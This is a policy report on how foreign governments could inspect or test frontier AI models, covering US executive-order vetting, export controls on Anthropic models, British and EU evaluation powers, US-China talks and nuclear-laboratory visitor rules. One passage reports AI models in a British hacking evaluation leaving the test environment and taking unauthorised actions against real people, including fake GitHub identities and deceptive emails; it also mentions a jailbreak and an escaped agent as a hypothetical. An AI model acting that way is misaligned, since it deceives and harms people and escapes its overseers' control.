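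Under Trump's executive order, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together, as eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* explains. The order states that it does not authorize a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

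This arrangement would be hard to reuse in an international agreement. If two states agreed to restrict models above a set level of cyber capability, both would need to know that level and how to test for it. A foreign inspector cannot check a model against a secret American benchmark, so the United States would have to disclose its tests or agree on a separate set. The Cairo Review also doubts that model evaluation should stay classified while AI systems may be close to improving themselves, because an agreement to manage self-improvement would have to include China.

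The administration completed the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. Outsiders know about it mainly from people who attended White House meetings and spoke to reporters. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. A covered model must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either condition.

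During the 30-day review, the framework limits employees' access to the model. The model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of everyone who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, and no single office runs it. Axios found it unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner.

The access logs would help an inspector by showing who had used a particular model and when. But the framework creates them for the American government, and companies left out of the meetings do not know its full terms.

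### How voluntary is it?

The Center for American Progress argues that a licensing system now exists in practice, despite the order's clause on licences. Its best evidence is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's best models, OpenAI limited the launch to a small group of partners and said the government had requested this. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider release. OpenAI may have agreed willingly, but Anthropic's experience showed that a company that refused could face export controls.

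The Cairo Review describes the order as state access without formal state control. Both descriptions can be right, because the company has no published legal duty to wait for approval, yet it may reasonably believe that releasing a model without it would be dangerous for its business. Such a company would be unlikely to admit a foreign inspector against the administration's wishes, whatever its formal rights.

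*Under the Radar*, by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues that the framework is too weak. It applies to models that companies plan to release, but their staff use newer models for months before release. In early 2026 the undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public ones. One of the institute's proposed remedies would require leading companies to give the government access to a model as soon as it matches or exceeds their previous best on the classified tests.

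The institute also says that more than half of the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals, and that perhaps as many as half of all their researchers are unvetted Chinese nationals. The article does not show how the institute reached the second estimate.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October President Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that "super intelligence" is the President's preferred term for AI in general. Its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The force reports to the President and his chief of staff.

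The force's reported tasks are more limited than its name suggests. It has 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the proper role of the federal government. It will also review how companies report breaches and other incidents, and suggest improvements under existing law. Its reported charter does not give it power to run a laboratory. But its leader, Clayton, is an intelligence chief who has said that "the risk of not being first is high". His report could easily recommend tighter control and is less likely to favour foreign access.

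Michael was more direct in an interview with The Information (*Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*), vowing to use executive tools, including export controls, against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government. The June action against Anthropic makes the threat believable. Export controls can also restrict what a company shows to foreigners inside the United States, so they could directly block a foreign inspection.

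The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force plans to coordinate investigations and prosecutions, including cases of misuse by foreign states, and to act as the department's contact with Clayton's group.

Six companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards, and has no legal force. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also promised minimum standards for internal controls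 by 31 January 2027. The companies will choose and pay the auditors themselves, so a foreign government would have little reason to rely on the results without doing its own checks.

### Control and secrecy in China

Beijing could probably take over its AI companies overnight, as American officials sometimes assume, but according to the Cairo Review it has little need to. The Chinese state already influences laboratories through cybersecurity reviews, compulsory registration of models, government purchasing, access to computing power and informal instructions. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and describes China as further from formal nationalisation than many Americans believe, but closer to effective state control than the United States is.

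Beijing also has reasons to limit state control. China's best laboratories depend on young researchers, commercial customers and open exchange with programmers abroad. A state-owned laboratory could have all the chips it needed and still fall behind if those researchers left. The Private Economy Promotion Law of 2025 reaffirms a place for private companies, and state-owned enterprises have been building computing centres that private laboratories can use.

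The Cairo Review predicts harsher measures if an indispensable laboratory resisted state guidance, a model caused a serious incident, or a crisis broke out over Taiwan. Even then, tighter licensing and compulsory government access would probably come before seizure. The Review finds no evidence that Chinese laboratories are deeply involved in the country's military industry. But a senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that the AI company DeepSeek was supporting Chinese military and intelligence operations. Both claims are hard to check from outside the laboratories, which is one reason an American government might want inspectors in them.

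China has also put pressure on individual researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information or that US authorities might detain them. Those who went anyway had to report their plans in advance and describe their meetings afterwards. The account relied on unnamed sources, and the authorities had published no such rule. Other press reports in March 2025 said that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports.

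China's formal rules are in its Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024. The law defines state secrets as matters that affect national security and interests, including matters of science and technology. It does not require the state to own the information, so a private laboratory's unpublished methods could qualify more easily than under the American order of 2009. The law also covers data that become secret when combined, much like the American rule on compilations. People whose jobs give them access to state secrets need permission to leave the country, and restrictions can continue after they change jobs.

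The revised law adds protection for "work secrets", information that falls short of a state secret but could cause harm if it leaked. The category is so broad that an engineer might not know whether it covered an ordinary answer about a training run. That would make candid interviews difficult, even at a company with nothing to hide. An American inspector visiting a private laboratory in Hangzhou would almost certainly need the state's approval, because managers who admitted her on their own authority would be taking a serious legal risk.

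## Which foreign bodies can examine American AI models now?

Among foreign bodies, the British government's AI Security Institute and the European Union's AI Office have the clearest access to American frontier models. The companies voluntarily let the institute test their models, while the AI Office can demand information and access under EU law. Neither can inspect a data centre in the United States, and in June 2026 the US government showed that it could cut off foreign access to a model with one letter. China has no comparable access, but it has begun talks with the United States about AI risks.

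### Britain's AI Security Institute

The institute is part of the British government's science and technology department. No British law requires an AI company to hand over a model, but the institute has tested several American models before their release under voluntary agreements with the developers. It normally uses an API, a connection through which it sends questions to a model and receives answers while the model runs on computers the company controls. Its staff can therefore work in Britain without a copy of the weights.

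Developers have sometimes given the institute more access than paying customers get. OpenAI says it has given the institute versions of its models that do not refuse dangerous requests, as well as unpublished details of its safeguards. Testers need such versions because, when a model refuses, they can't see what it could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards.

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that one of the institute's evaluations went wrong in July 2026. The institute was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the models internet access and turned off important classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. The models strayed from the test environment and took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos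 5. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, sent deceptive emails, and tried to manipulate the people who maintain real software projects. The institute traced the actions to a few connected behaviours, but researchers still do not fully understand why the models moved on to real targets. The institute is now building new network controls and live monitoring.

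In the test, employees of a foreign government ran two of the most capable American hacking models with important protections switched off, which shows how much a company may let an ally do. The test also gives American officials a reason besides spying to worry about foreign testers, since even a loyal and well-meaning tester can let a dangerous model loose on the internet.

### The EU's AI Office

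The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It enforces the AI Act, which covers general-purpose models offered on the European market wherever the developer is based. Developers of these models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission ask a developer for the technical documentation that the Act requires, and for any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Office may first hold a less formal discussion with the developer.

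Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model itself if the answers under Article 91 were not enough to judge compliance, or if the Office wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It can ask for access through an API or by other technical means, including source code, which at a frontier laboratory would probably contain algorithmic secrets.

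If a developer ignores a request for information or refuses access for an evaluation, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million.

Neither article allows officials to enter a building. The Act also does not cover most research and testing before a model reaches the market, so the Office will usually see a model later than the British institute does. The Office would have little power over a model that a laboratory kept for its own research and never sold in Europe.

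*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, says laboratories are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. Britain's AI Security Institute cannot fine anyone, which probably helps explain why companies show it so much. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but does not define the term. RUSI expects evaluators to need more access as models become more sophisticated, so the vague standard may become a bigger problem.

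### How testing a model differs from inspecting a site

Suppose again that the United States and China have agreed to limit the computation used to train a model. A tester with the British institute's access could discover that an American model is very good at writing malicious software, but she would have little idea how much computation went into training it. She also could not rule out that the developer had a larger model elsewhere.

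| What the foreign body wants to know | Testing a model through an API | Inspecting the site |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Good evidence, if the company removes the safeguards | Little evidence, unless the visit includes tests |
| How much computation trained it | Almost no evidence | Chip counts and job logs |
| Whether the tested model is the declared one | Mostly the company's word | A person or device can compare the weights |
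| Whether a stronger, undeclared model exists | No evidence | Partial evidence, from accounting for the chips |

API access is also easier for the company to grant than a visit because it carries less risk. A remote tester never sees the company's premises or meets its staff, and the company can record every question she asks. She could collect answers that help her government imitate the model, but she cannot glimpse a new method on a whiteboard. The company can also end the test at any moment by closing her account.

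The Chinese company Alibaba publishes weights for Qwen, which RUSI notes is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. American officials can run Qwen on their own machines without asking anyone in China. Chinese officials cannot do the same with the leading American models, which are closed. American negotiators may therefore have less to gain from exchanging model tests than from entry to Chinese data centres, where a laboratory could be keeping unreleased models.

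### The order of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that, according to RUSI, told the company to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national". Anthropic had released Fable 5, a general-use model of the same class as Mythos, three days earlier. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, and Fortune (2026) reported that it included Anthropic's non-citizen employees.

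The government was worried about a reported jailbreak, a way to bypass the controls that stop people misusing a model. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them. Outsiders could not judge who was right, because the government published neither the order nor its reasons.

The legal basis is also partly inferred. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that Lutnick most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's main authority over goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Act lets the department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Officials had sent such "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and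 chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concerned particular customers, but this one covered every foreign national, a breadth that Just Security calls unprecedented.

RUSI quotes a justification that refers to "emerging and foundational technologies", the 2018 Act's phrase for technologies that the government should identify and control because they are essential to national security. That supports Just Security's view of which law was involved, though it points to a different part of the law from the one on weapons of mass destruction. Whichever power Lutnick used, American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in San Francisco as an export, so the company could not comply just by blocking users abroad.

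Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, Americans included. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports that Amazon's cloud service, at Anthropic's request, withdrew them from all users in all regions. Anthropic's other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to determine users' nationality. Companies that sell to millions of people online generally do not have such controls.

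The company called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop the release of new frontier models. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

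Soon afterwards, European leaders met President Trump and the heads of several AI companies at the G7 summit in Evian. RUSI reports that they did not discuss the directive. After a meeting there, Trump said that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, and the White House and the company began working on a way to assess how serious a flaw in a model is. The allies whose citizens had lost access seem to have had no part in this. By July the British institute was testing Mythos 5, so Washington must have lifted the ban or made an exception.

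No public evidence suggests that Lutnick was trying to stop foreign governments from testing American models. His wording still covered them, because a British official in London is a foreign national like any foreign customer. The institute's agreement with the company was voluntary and could not override an American legal order. This makes the institute's access a weak precedent for a treaty. Even with closely allied governments, a willing company and no visit to a sensitive site, the access depended on a decision that one American official could reverse overnight.

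EU law would not have solved the problem. If the AI Office demands access to a model under Article 92 while an American order forbids the company to show it to foreigners, the company must risk either a fine in Europe or breaking export law at home. In 2025, Microsoft tried to reassure European customers about a similar danger by promising to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. A lawsuit might eventually restore access, but an evaluator investigating an urgent risk could not wait for the judgment.

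RUSI fears that such orders will push allies to build their own models or rely more on open ones. A group of British companies, including BAE Systems and Babcock, has announced plans to design a "fully sovereign" frontier model. British officials could examine that model without permission from Washington, but doing so would not help them learn what the American laboratories were doing.

### Allied governments and the unpublished framework

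The administration has not said publicly whether an allied government can be one of the "trusted partners" that receive a new model after the American review under Executive Order 14409. The EU declined to comment for Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, and Britain did not respond. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unsettled whether the framework bars companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

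If the British institute counts as a trusted partner, it may still have to wait for the Americans to finish their review. Nolan reports that officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. A developer that submits a nearly finished model and wants to start selling it after the month-long American review will leave a second government little time for tests. The institute could receive the model before the public does but too late to influence its release.

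If the institute does not count, the consequences depend on terms that only the participating companies and the administration have seen. The framework might regulate only the American review and leave companies free to make their own arrangements with the British government, or it might forbid such arrangements. Axios expected it to include requirements on confidentiality, insider risk and nondisclosure. Any of these could prevent a developer from telling British testers what American testers had found, even if the British testers could use the same model.

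An ally also cannot determine on its own which models the framework covers, because the test for cyber capability is classified. RUSI contrasts this with the EU's powers, whose terms are public. RUSI accepts that governments may have good reasons to examine models and objects mainly to the secrecy of the American criteria. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would place oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, told Fortune that the work belongs in an agency where it "can be seen and questioned". Public rules of this kind could still exclude foreign testers, but allied governments would at least know what the rules were.

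### The American–Chinese dialogue

American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. After the summit, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the Americans call the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese call them the AI Dialogue. The dialogue's stated purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits.

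Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a notification system that would fall far short of a comprehensive agreement. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites in the other country might trigger an alert. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify each other. Triolo thought the channel would last only if both sides could protect the sensitive information shared through it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

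An alert is a kind of declaration that no inspector checks. If China reports that an agent escaped from a laboratory in Hangzhou and that engineers have shut it down, the United States has to trust the report or use its spies to check it. The domestic reporting systems that Triolo describes could be more useful for verification in the long run, because they would create records that an inspector might one day ask to see.

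Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went a little further on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. This could be a first step towards verification, because the two states would need to understand each other's tests to examine each other's models. But the secrecy of the American cyber tests could limit the exchange. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

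Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump, who had previously resisted AI regulation, told reporters the next day that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when negotiators would write them.

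Bessent was more specific in a television interview that day, saying the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks includes this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. By the end of November, neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports.

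None of these announcements mentions inspectors or visits to laboratories. Meanwhile, American policy on access was becoming stricter. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's use of advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

The military promise would also be a very hard place to begin inspections. To check it, American and Chinese officers would each have to see how the other side's commanders receive and approve recommendations from their software. Both armed forces would probably be more reluctant to show foreigners this process than almost anything else.

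## What keeps foreigners out of the American weapons laboratories?

An escorted Chinese inspector could enter a laboratory that followed the SL5 draft, a private standard with no nationality rule. At Los Alamos, several acts of Congress would restrict her entry, and satisfying one would not satisfy the others. Some of their rules protect information wherever it is, while others protect the site by excluding people based on citizenship, even from rooms that hold nothing secret. A cabinet secretary can waive some of these rules, but the oldest one gives Congress a chance to object.

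### Restricted Data and the break with Britain

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes nuclear-weapon information secret from the moment someone creates it, without an official having to classify it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". On the government's reading, a physicist who worked out a bomb design at home, without seeing any official papers, would have produced Restricted Data. The courts have never settled whether that reading is constitutional. In 1979 the government won an injunction that stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before an appeals court ruled.

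Section 144 of the Act lists the purposes for which the government may share Restricted Data with other countries. The Energy Department may share information on civilian subjects such as reactors, and the Defense Department may give allies what they need for joint defence plans and training. The government may help a country with weapon design only if that country has already made substantial progress towards its own atomic weapons. In 1994, as the American laboratories were starting to work with Russian ones, Congress added further purposes, including verifying a treaty.

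Before sharing data with another government for military purposes or verification, American officials negotiate an "agreement for cooperation" with it. The President must then determine in writing that the agreement will promote the common defence and pose no unreasonable risk to it. Congress has 60 days of continuous session to block the agreement by passing a joint resolution. Since the President can veto that resolution, opponents may need a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

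The original Act of August 1946 was much stricter. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed to continue the partnership after victory. Their agreement was secret, and most members of Congress who voted for the Act did not know about it. The Act cut Britain off along with everyone else. It stopped exchanges even on the industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that "effective and enforceable international safeguards" against military use were in place. Congress never made that declaration. Britain built its own bomb, tested it in October 1952, and regained access to American weapon designs only after Congress changed the law in 1958.

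The wartime promise failed because it was an agreement between two leaders, and the 1946 Act, a statute, overrode it. If Congress passed a similar secrecy law for AI, a president's promise to let Chinese inspectors into the laboratories would have the same weakness. The 1946 Act also required safeguards to be in place before information could be shared, although an international inspectorate would have needed some of that information to set up the safeguards.

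### Contractors and foreign owners

Contractors run the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, for the government. Their employees need clearances from the Energy Department, which calls its highest level Q. The limited authorisation available to non-citizens under the industrial security manual cannot replace these clearances, because it excludes Restricted Data and anything that officials have not approved for release to the person's home country.

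The manual also regulates who may own a cleared company. A company is under foreign ownership, control or influence if a foreign interest has the power to steer its decisions in a way that could expose secrets, even if that power is never used. The remedy depends on how much power the foreign interest has. If a foreign shareholder cannot appoint a director, the board may only have to pass a resolution that excludes the shareholder from classified work. A foreign owner with real control may have to hand its votes to cleared American citizens. Alternatively, it can keep a say in the business under a special security agreement, but the company may then need a separate government decision before it can get access to Restricted Data or other highly protected information.

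These rules could affect inspections even though an inspector owns no shares, because the government's questionnaire on foreign interests also asks companies about their contracts and arrangements with foreign persons. If a frontier laboratory with classified contracts privately agreed to regular Chinese inspections, it would presumably have to report the arrangement, and officials might conclude that the arrangement gave the Chinese government influence over the company. An agreement between the two governments would be safer for the laboratory, because the American government would already have accepted the inspections.

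### Deemed exports

Export law covers information that is neither classified nor owned by the government. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that foreigner's country, called a deemed export. The regulations go by the foreigner's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so a researcher who left China and became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. Someone with an American green card does not count as foreign.

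The definition of a release makes inspection difficult because it includes conversations, as well as "visual or other inspection" of an item if the inspection reveals controlled technology. If an American laboratory's training code is under export control, an engineer who shows a Chinese inspector ten lines of it on a screen has exported those lines to China, even if the inspector takes no notes. If the engineer says only that 20,000 chips ran for 90 days, he has probably released no controlled technology, because the inspector could not use those numbers to build or train anything.

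The regulations exempt published information and basic research that scientists intend to publish. That exemption once covered much of the work in AI, but it does not cover algorithmic secrets. A company can apply to the Commerce Department for a licence to show these secrets to a particular person. Officials from other departments may review the application, but Congress has no role in approving it.

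### The visitors of the 1990s

The Energy Department also has a system for approving foreign visitors to its own laboratories. After the Cold War it wanted more scientific cooperation and admitted thousands of them. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, said in a statement, *DOE Security* (1996), that nearly 6,000 foreigners a year visited the weapons laboratories between January 1993 and June 1996, 55% more than in 1986 and 1987.

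Few of the foreign visitors went near secret work. Most stayed in "controlled areas", which are closed to the public but contain no classified research. The department told the auditors that classified visits were mainly for British citizens and people from other NATO countries.

A 1992 department order required official approval for any visit to a security area or any discussion of a sensitive subject, such as how to detect nuclear tests. People from countries on the department's sensitive list also needed a background check if they were staying for more than 30 days. Agencies such as the FBI and the CIA searched their files for the visitor's name. The department rarely refused anyone because of the result, but used it to tighten the escort, shorten the stay or restrict the buildings and topics.

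In August 1994 Los Alamos and Sandia obtained a partial exemption, because the checks were causing backlogs and some visitors had to cancel. From then on the two laboratories requested checks only for people who planned to enter a security area or discuss a sensitive subject. GAO's *DOE Needs to Improve Controls Over Foreign Visitors to Weapons Laboratories* (1997) gives the results for 1994 to 1996:

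| Laboratory | Background checks | Visitors from sensitive countries | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 139 | 2,714 | 5% |
| Livermore | 700 | 1,602 | 44% |
| Sandia | 53 | 1,156 | 5% |
| Total | 892 | 5,472 | 16% |

Government Executive (1997) reported that the total included 1,464 visitors from China, of whom the department checked 199, and 2,237 from Russia, of whom it checked 451.

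About 4% of the checks turned up derogatory information, such as a suspected link to an intelligence service. At that rate, about 180 of the 4,580 unchecked visitors would have had a similar record. The true number may have been lower, since Los Alamos and Sandia reserved their checks for the more sensitive visits. The auditors documented 13 people with suspected intelligence connections who entered those two laboratories unchecked. They could not confirm that any of these visits had damaged American security.

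The auditors also found carelessness inside the laboratories. Staff at one laboratory left boxes marked "sensitive materials" in a hallway that foreign visitors used. Another laboratory sent 11 foreign nationals a newsletter containing classified information. Some visitors could enter buildings in the controlled areas at any hour without an escort. The laboratories had identified 72 visits as involving sensitive subjects, but the auditors examined 167 others and found many that also seemed to involve them. The scientist hosting the visitor usually decided whether a subject was sensitive, and neither the hosts nor the department was sure what the word covered.

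The department accepted all the recommendations, though it thought the auditors gave background checks too much weight. That was a fair point, because a clean check shows only that the agencies have no damaging information about a visitor. But when the department had not run a check, it could not adjust the visitor's escort to any known risk.

### The exchange with China's weapons academy

American and Chinese nuclear scientists had been making low-profile visits to each other's laboratories since the 1980s. In July 1994 the State Department asked for a more organised programme. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle 1998) describes the result from the viewpoint of Sandia, where Prindle managed the China projects. The three American weapons laboratories were to work with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, on arms control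 and on stopping the spread of such weapons. The programme had unofficial status and no government officials took part in the exchanges, but a group from the State Department, the Pentagon, the White House and other American agencies supervised them closely. Each side paid its own costs, whereas American money supported much of the parallel work with Russia.

The main project was a joint demonstration of ways to guard and account for nuclear material, planned for July 1998 at a civilian nuclear institute outside Beijing. The Chinese supplied the room, the material and the measuring instruments, while the Americans supplied sensors, alarm displays and accounting software. In August 1997 American scientists also held a workshop in Beijing on how weapons laboratories help control nuclear exports. Eighteen people from the Chinese academy travelled 28 hours to attend. The American embassy called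 the workshop the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear industry.

The Chinese turned down some proposals. In 1996 the Americans suggested that both countries analyse the ground vibrations from mining explosions, so that the monitoring network for the nuclear test ban would not mistake them for nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because it feared the data could help the Americans calculate the power of past Chinese explosions. This was a clear case of the transparency–security trade-off, with China as the host.

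In the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *U.S.-China Mission Rushes Bomb-Grade Nuclear Fuel Out of Africa* (2017), Nancy Hayden, a Sandia specialist who took part, remembered another obstacle. The Americans insisted on "transparency", a word that reminded their Chinese colleagues of the Cultural Revolution, when the authorities made people write confessions and inform on their families. She still thought the relationship was a major result in itself, because it gave the Americans their only view of that community.

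The programme's scientists were learning how they might one day verify an agreement. The programme ended when its first joint projects had barely begun, and it never came close to inspecting a secret site.

### The Cox Report

In May 1999 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including the most advanced, the W88, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. The committee also blamed the laboratory exchanges. Di Capua (1999), in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*, quotes its argument that visits and conferences let Chinese scientists meet American weapons scientists outside official meetings, which made the Americans easier to target.

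That spring, American intelligence agencies confirmed in their own assessment that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying, and that this had "probably accelerated" its programme. The disagreement was about how much China had gained and whether the visitors had anything to do with it.

The Cox committee had little time to build its case about the loss of W88 warhead secrets. John Spratt, a Democratic member, recalled in the Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* that the committee's staff learned of the loss only in mid-October 1998. The committee held hearings on it in November and December and sent its recommendations to the President in early January. The Los Angeles Times' *House Report on Spying Leans Toward Dire Side* reported that two senior Energy Department officials disagreed sharply about the damage and that the committee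 relied heavily on the more pessimistic one.

In December 1999, the scientists Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues replied in detail in *The Cox Committee Report*, a collection from Stanford University. They found that the Cox committee never separated what China might have stolen from what it had worked out alone or read in public sources. An earlier intelligence review had concluded that nobody could determine the share of each. Johnston and colleagues also thought it extremely unlikely that stolen information could give China a new generation of warheads without nuclear tests, and China had signed the test ban in 1996.

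The Stanford scientists said that no report had presented evidence of Chinese scientists abusing their visits, though they admitted that part of the committee's evidence might still be classified. Di Capua, a Livermore physicist who also contributed to the Stanford collection, argued that the exchange's organisers had recognised the risk of leaks from the beginning and had taken steps to control it. He was defending his own laboratory's work, and the collection's editor had once directed Livermore, so both had inside knowledge but also an interest in the outcome.

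The auditors' findings partly support the committee, since unescorted visitors did have chances to collect information and cultivate contacts. But those findings concern the general visitor system, which admitted thousands of people for all kinds of research. The arms control exchange was small and closely supervised, and no public evidence connects it to the stolen warhead data. Panofsky objected in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation* that the committee had counted only the losses from scientific contact, without trying to weigh them against the benefits.

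In December 1999 a grand jury indicted Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-American physicist at Los Alamos, on 59 counts. He spent nine months in solitary confinement before the government's case collapsed, and then pleaded guilty to one count of illegally retaining defence information. Rules on foreign visitors would not have applied to Lee, because he was an employee of the laboratory.

By then the exchange was over. The director of the Chinese weapons academy wanted an American apology before the exchange could resume, and none came. In 2017 scientists from China's civilian institute were again working with the American laboratories, on projects such as removing bomb-grade uranium from a reactor in Ghana, but the weapons academy had not returned.

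### From the moratorium to the 2025 ban

In October 1999 Congress closed the non-public areas of the weapons laboratories to any "citizen or agent" of a sensitive country (U.S. Code, *Restrictions on access to national laboratories by foreign visitors from sensitive countries*). The scandal was about China, but the moratorium covered many other countries. *Bill Introduced to Prohibit Visits by Some Scientists to Three DOE Labs* (1999), an American Institute of Physics bulletin, includes India, Israel, Russia and Taiwan among the sensitive places.

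The Arms Control Association reports that, besides restricting entry, the law prohibited contact with laboratory scientists and use of the laboratories' computers, including unclassified ones. Officials granted a few waivers, but the moratorium disrupted cooperation with countries that had no part in the scandal. It was meant to be temporary, and Congress would lift it 45 days after the heads of the FBI and the CIA and the Energy Department's counterintelligence director certified that the visitor programmes met new security requirements.

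The present ban has no such end date. Congress enacted it as section 3112 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, and it took effect on 15 April 2025. AIP reported that the Biden administration had objected to an earlier version, which named only China and Russia, saying it would "severely limit" talks with experts from those countries on nonproliferation. The final version added Iran and North Korea.

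In December 2025 Congress moved the text to a new place in the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors*. It restricts access by citizens and agents of the four countries to non-public facilities that directly support the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. These facilities may be at the weapons laboratories, weapons factories or sites that support the navy's nuclear reactors. American citizens and permanent residents are exempt, even if they also hold one of the four nationalities.

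The Secretary of Energy can waive the ban for an individual, but has to certify four things to Congress at least 30 days before the visit:

- Admitting the person serves American national security interests.
- The person will see no classified information or Restricted Data.
- The department has consulted other agencies about reducing the risks.
- The background review found no previously unreported link to the military or intelligence services of one of the four countries.

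Congress does not have to approve the waiver. The 30-day requirement would rule out a surprise inspection by someone new, though the Secretary could perhaps certify a list of inspectors in advance. The last condition depends on disclosure, so a Chinese officer who declared her military position could satisfy it, but a civilian who concealed an old army job could not.

The law allows inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. It also allows exchanges of information on nonproliferation or counterterrorism under a treaty or another legally binding agreement. The old exchange with China was based on letters between officials and laboratory directors, so today it would probably need a waiver for each Chinese visitor. An agreement on AI would have to be legally binding, and lawyers would have to argue that limiting AI counts as nonproliferation.

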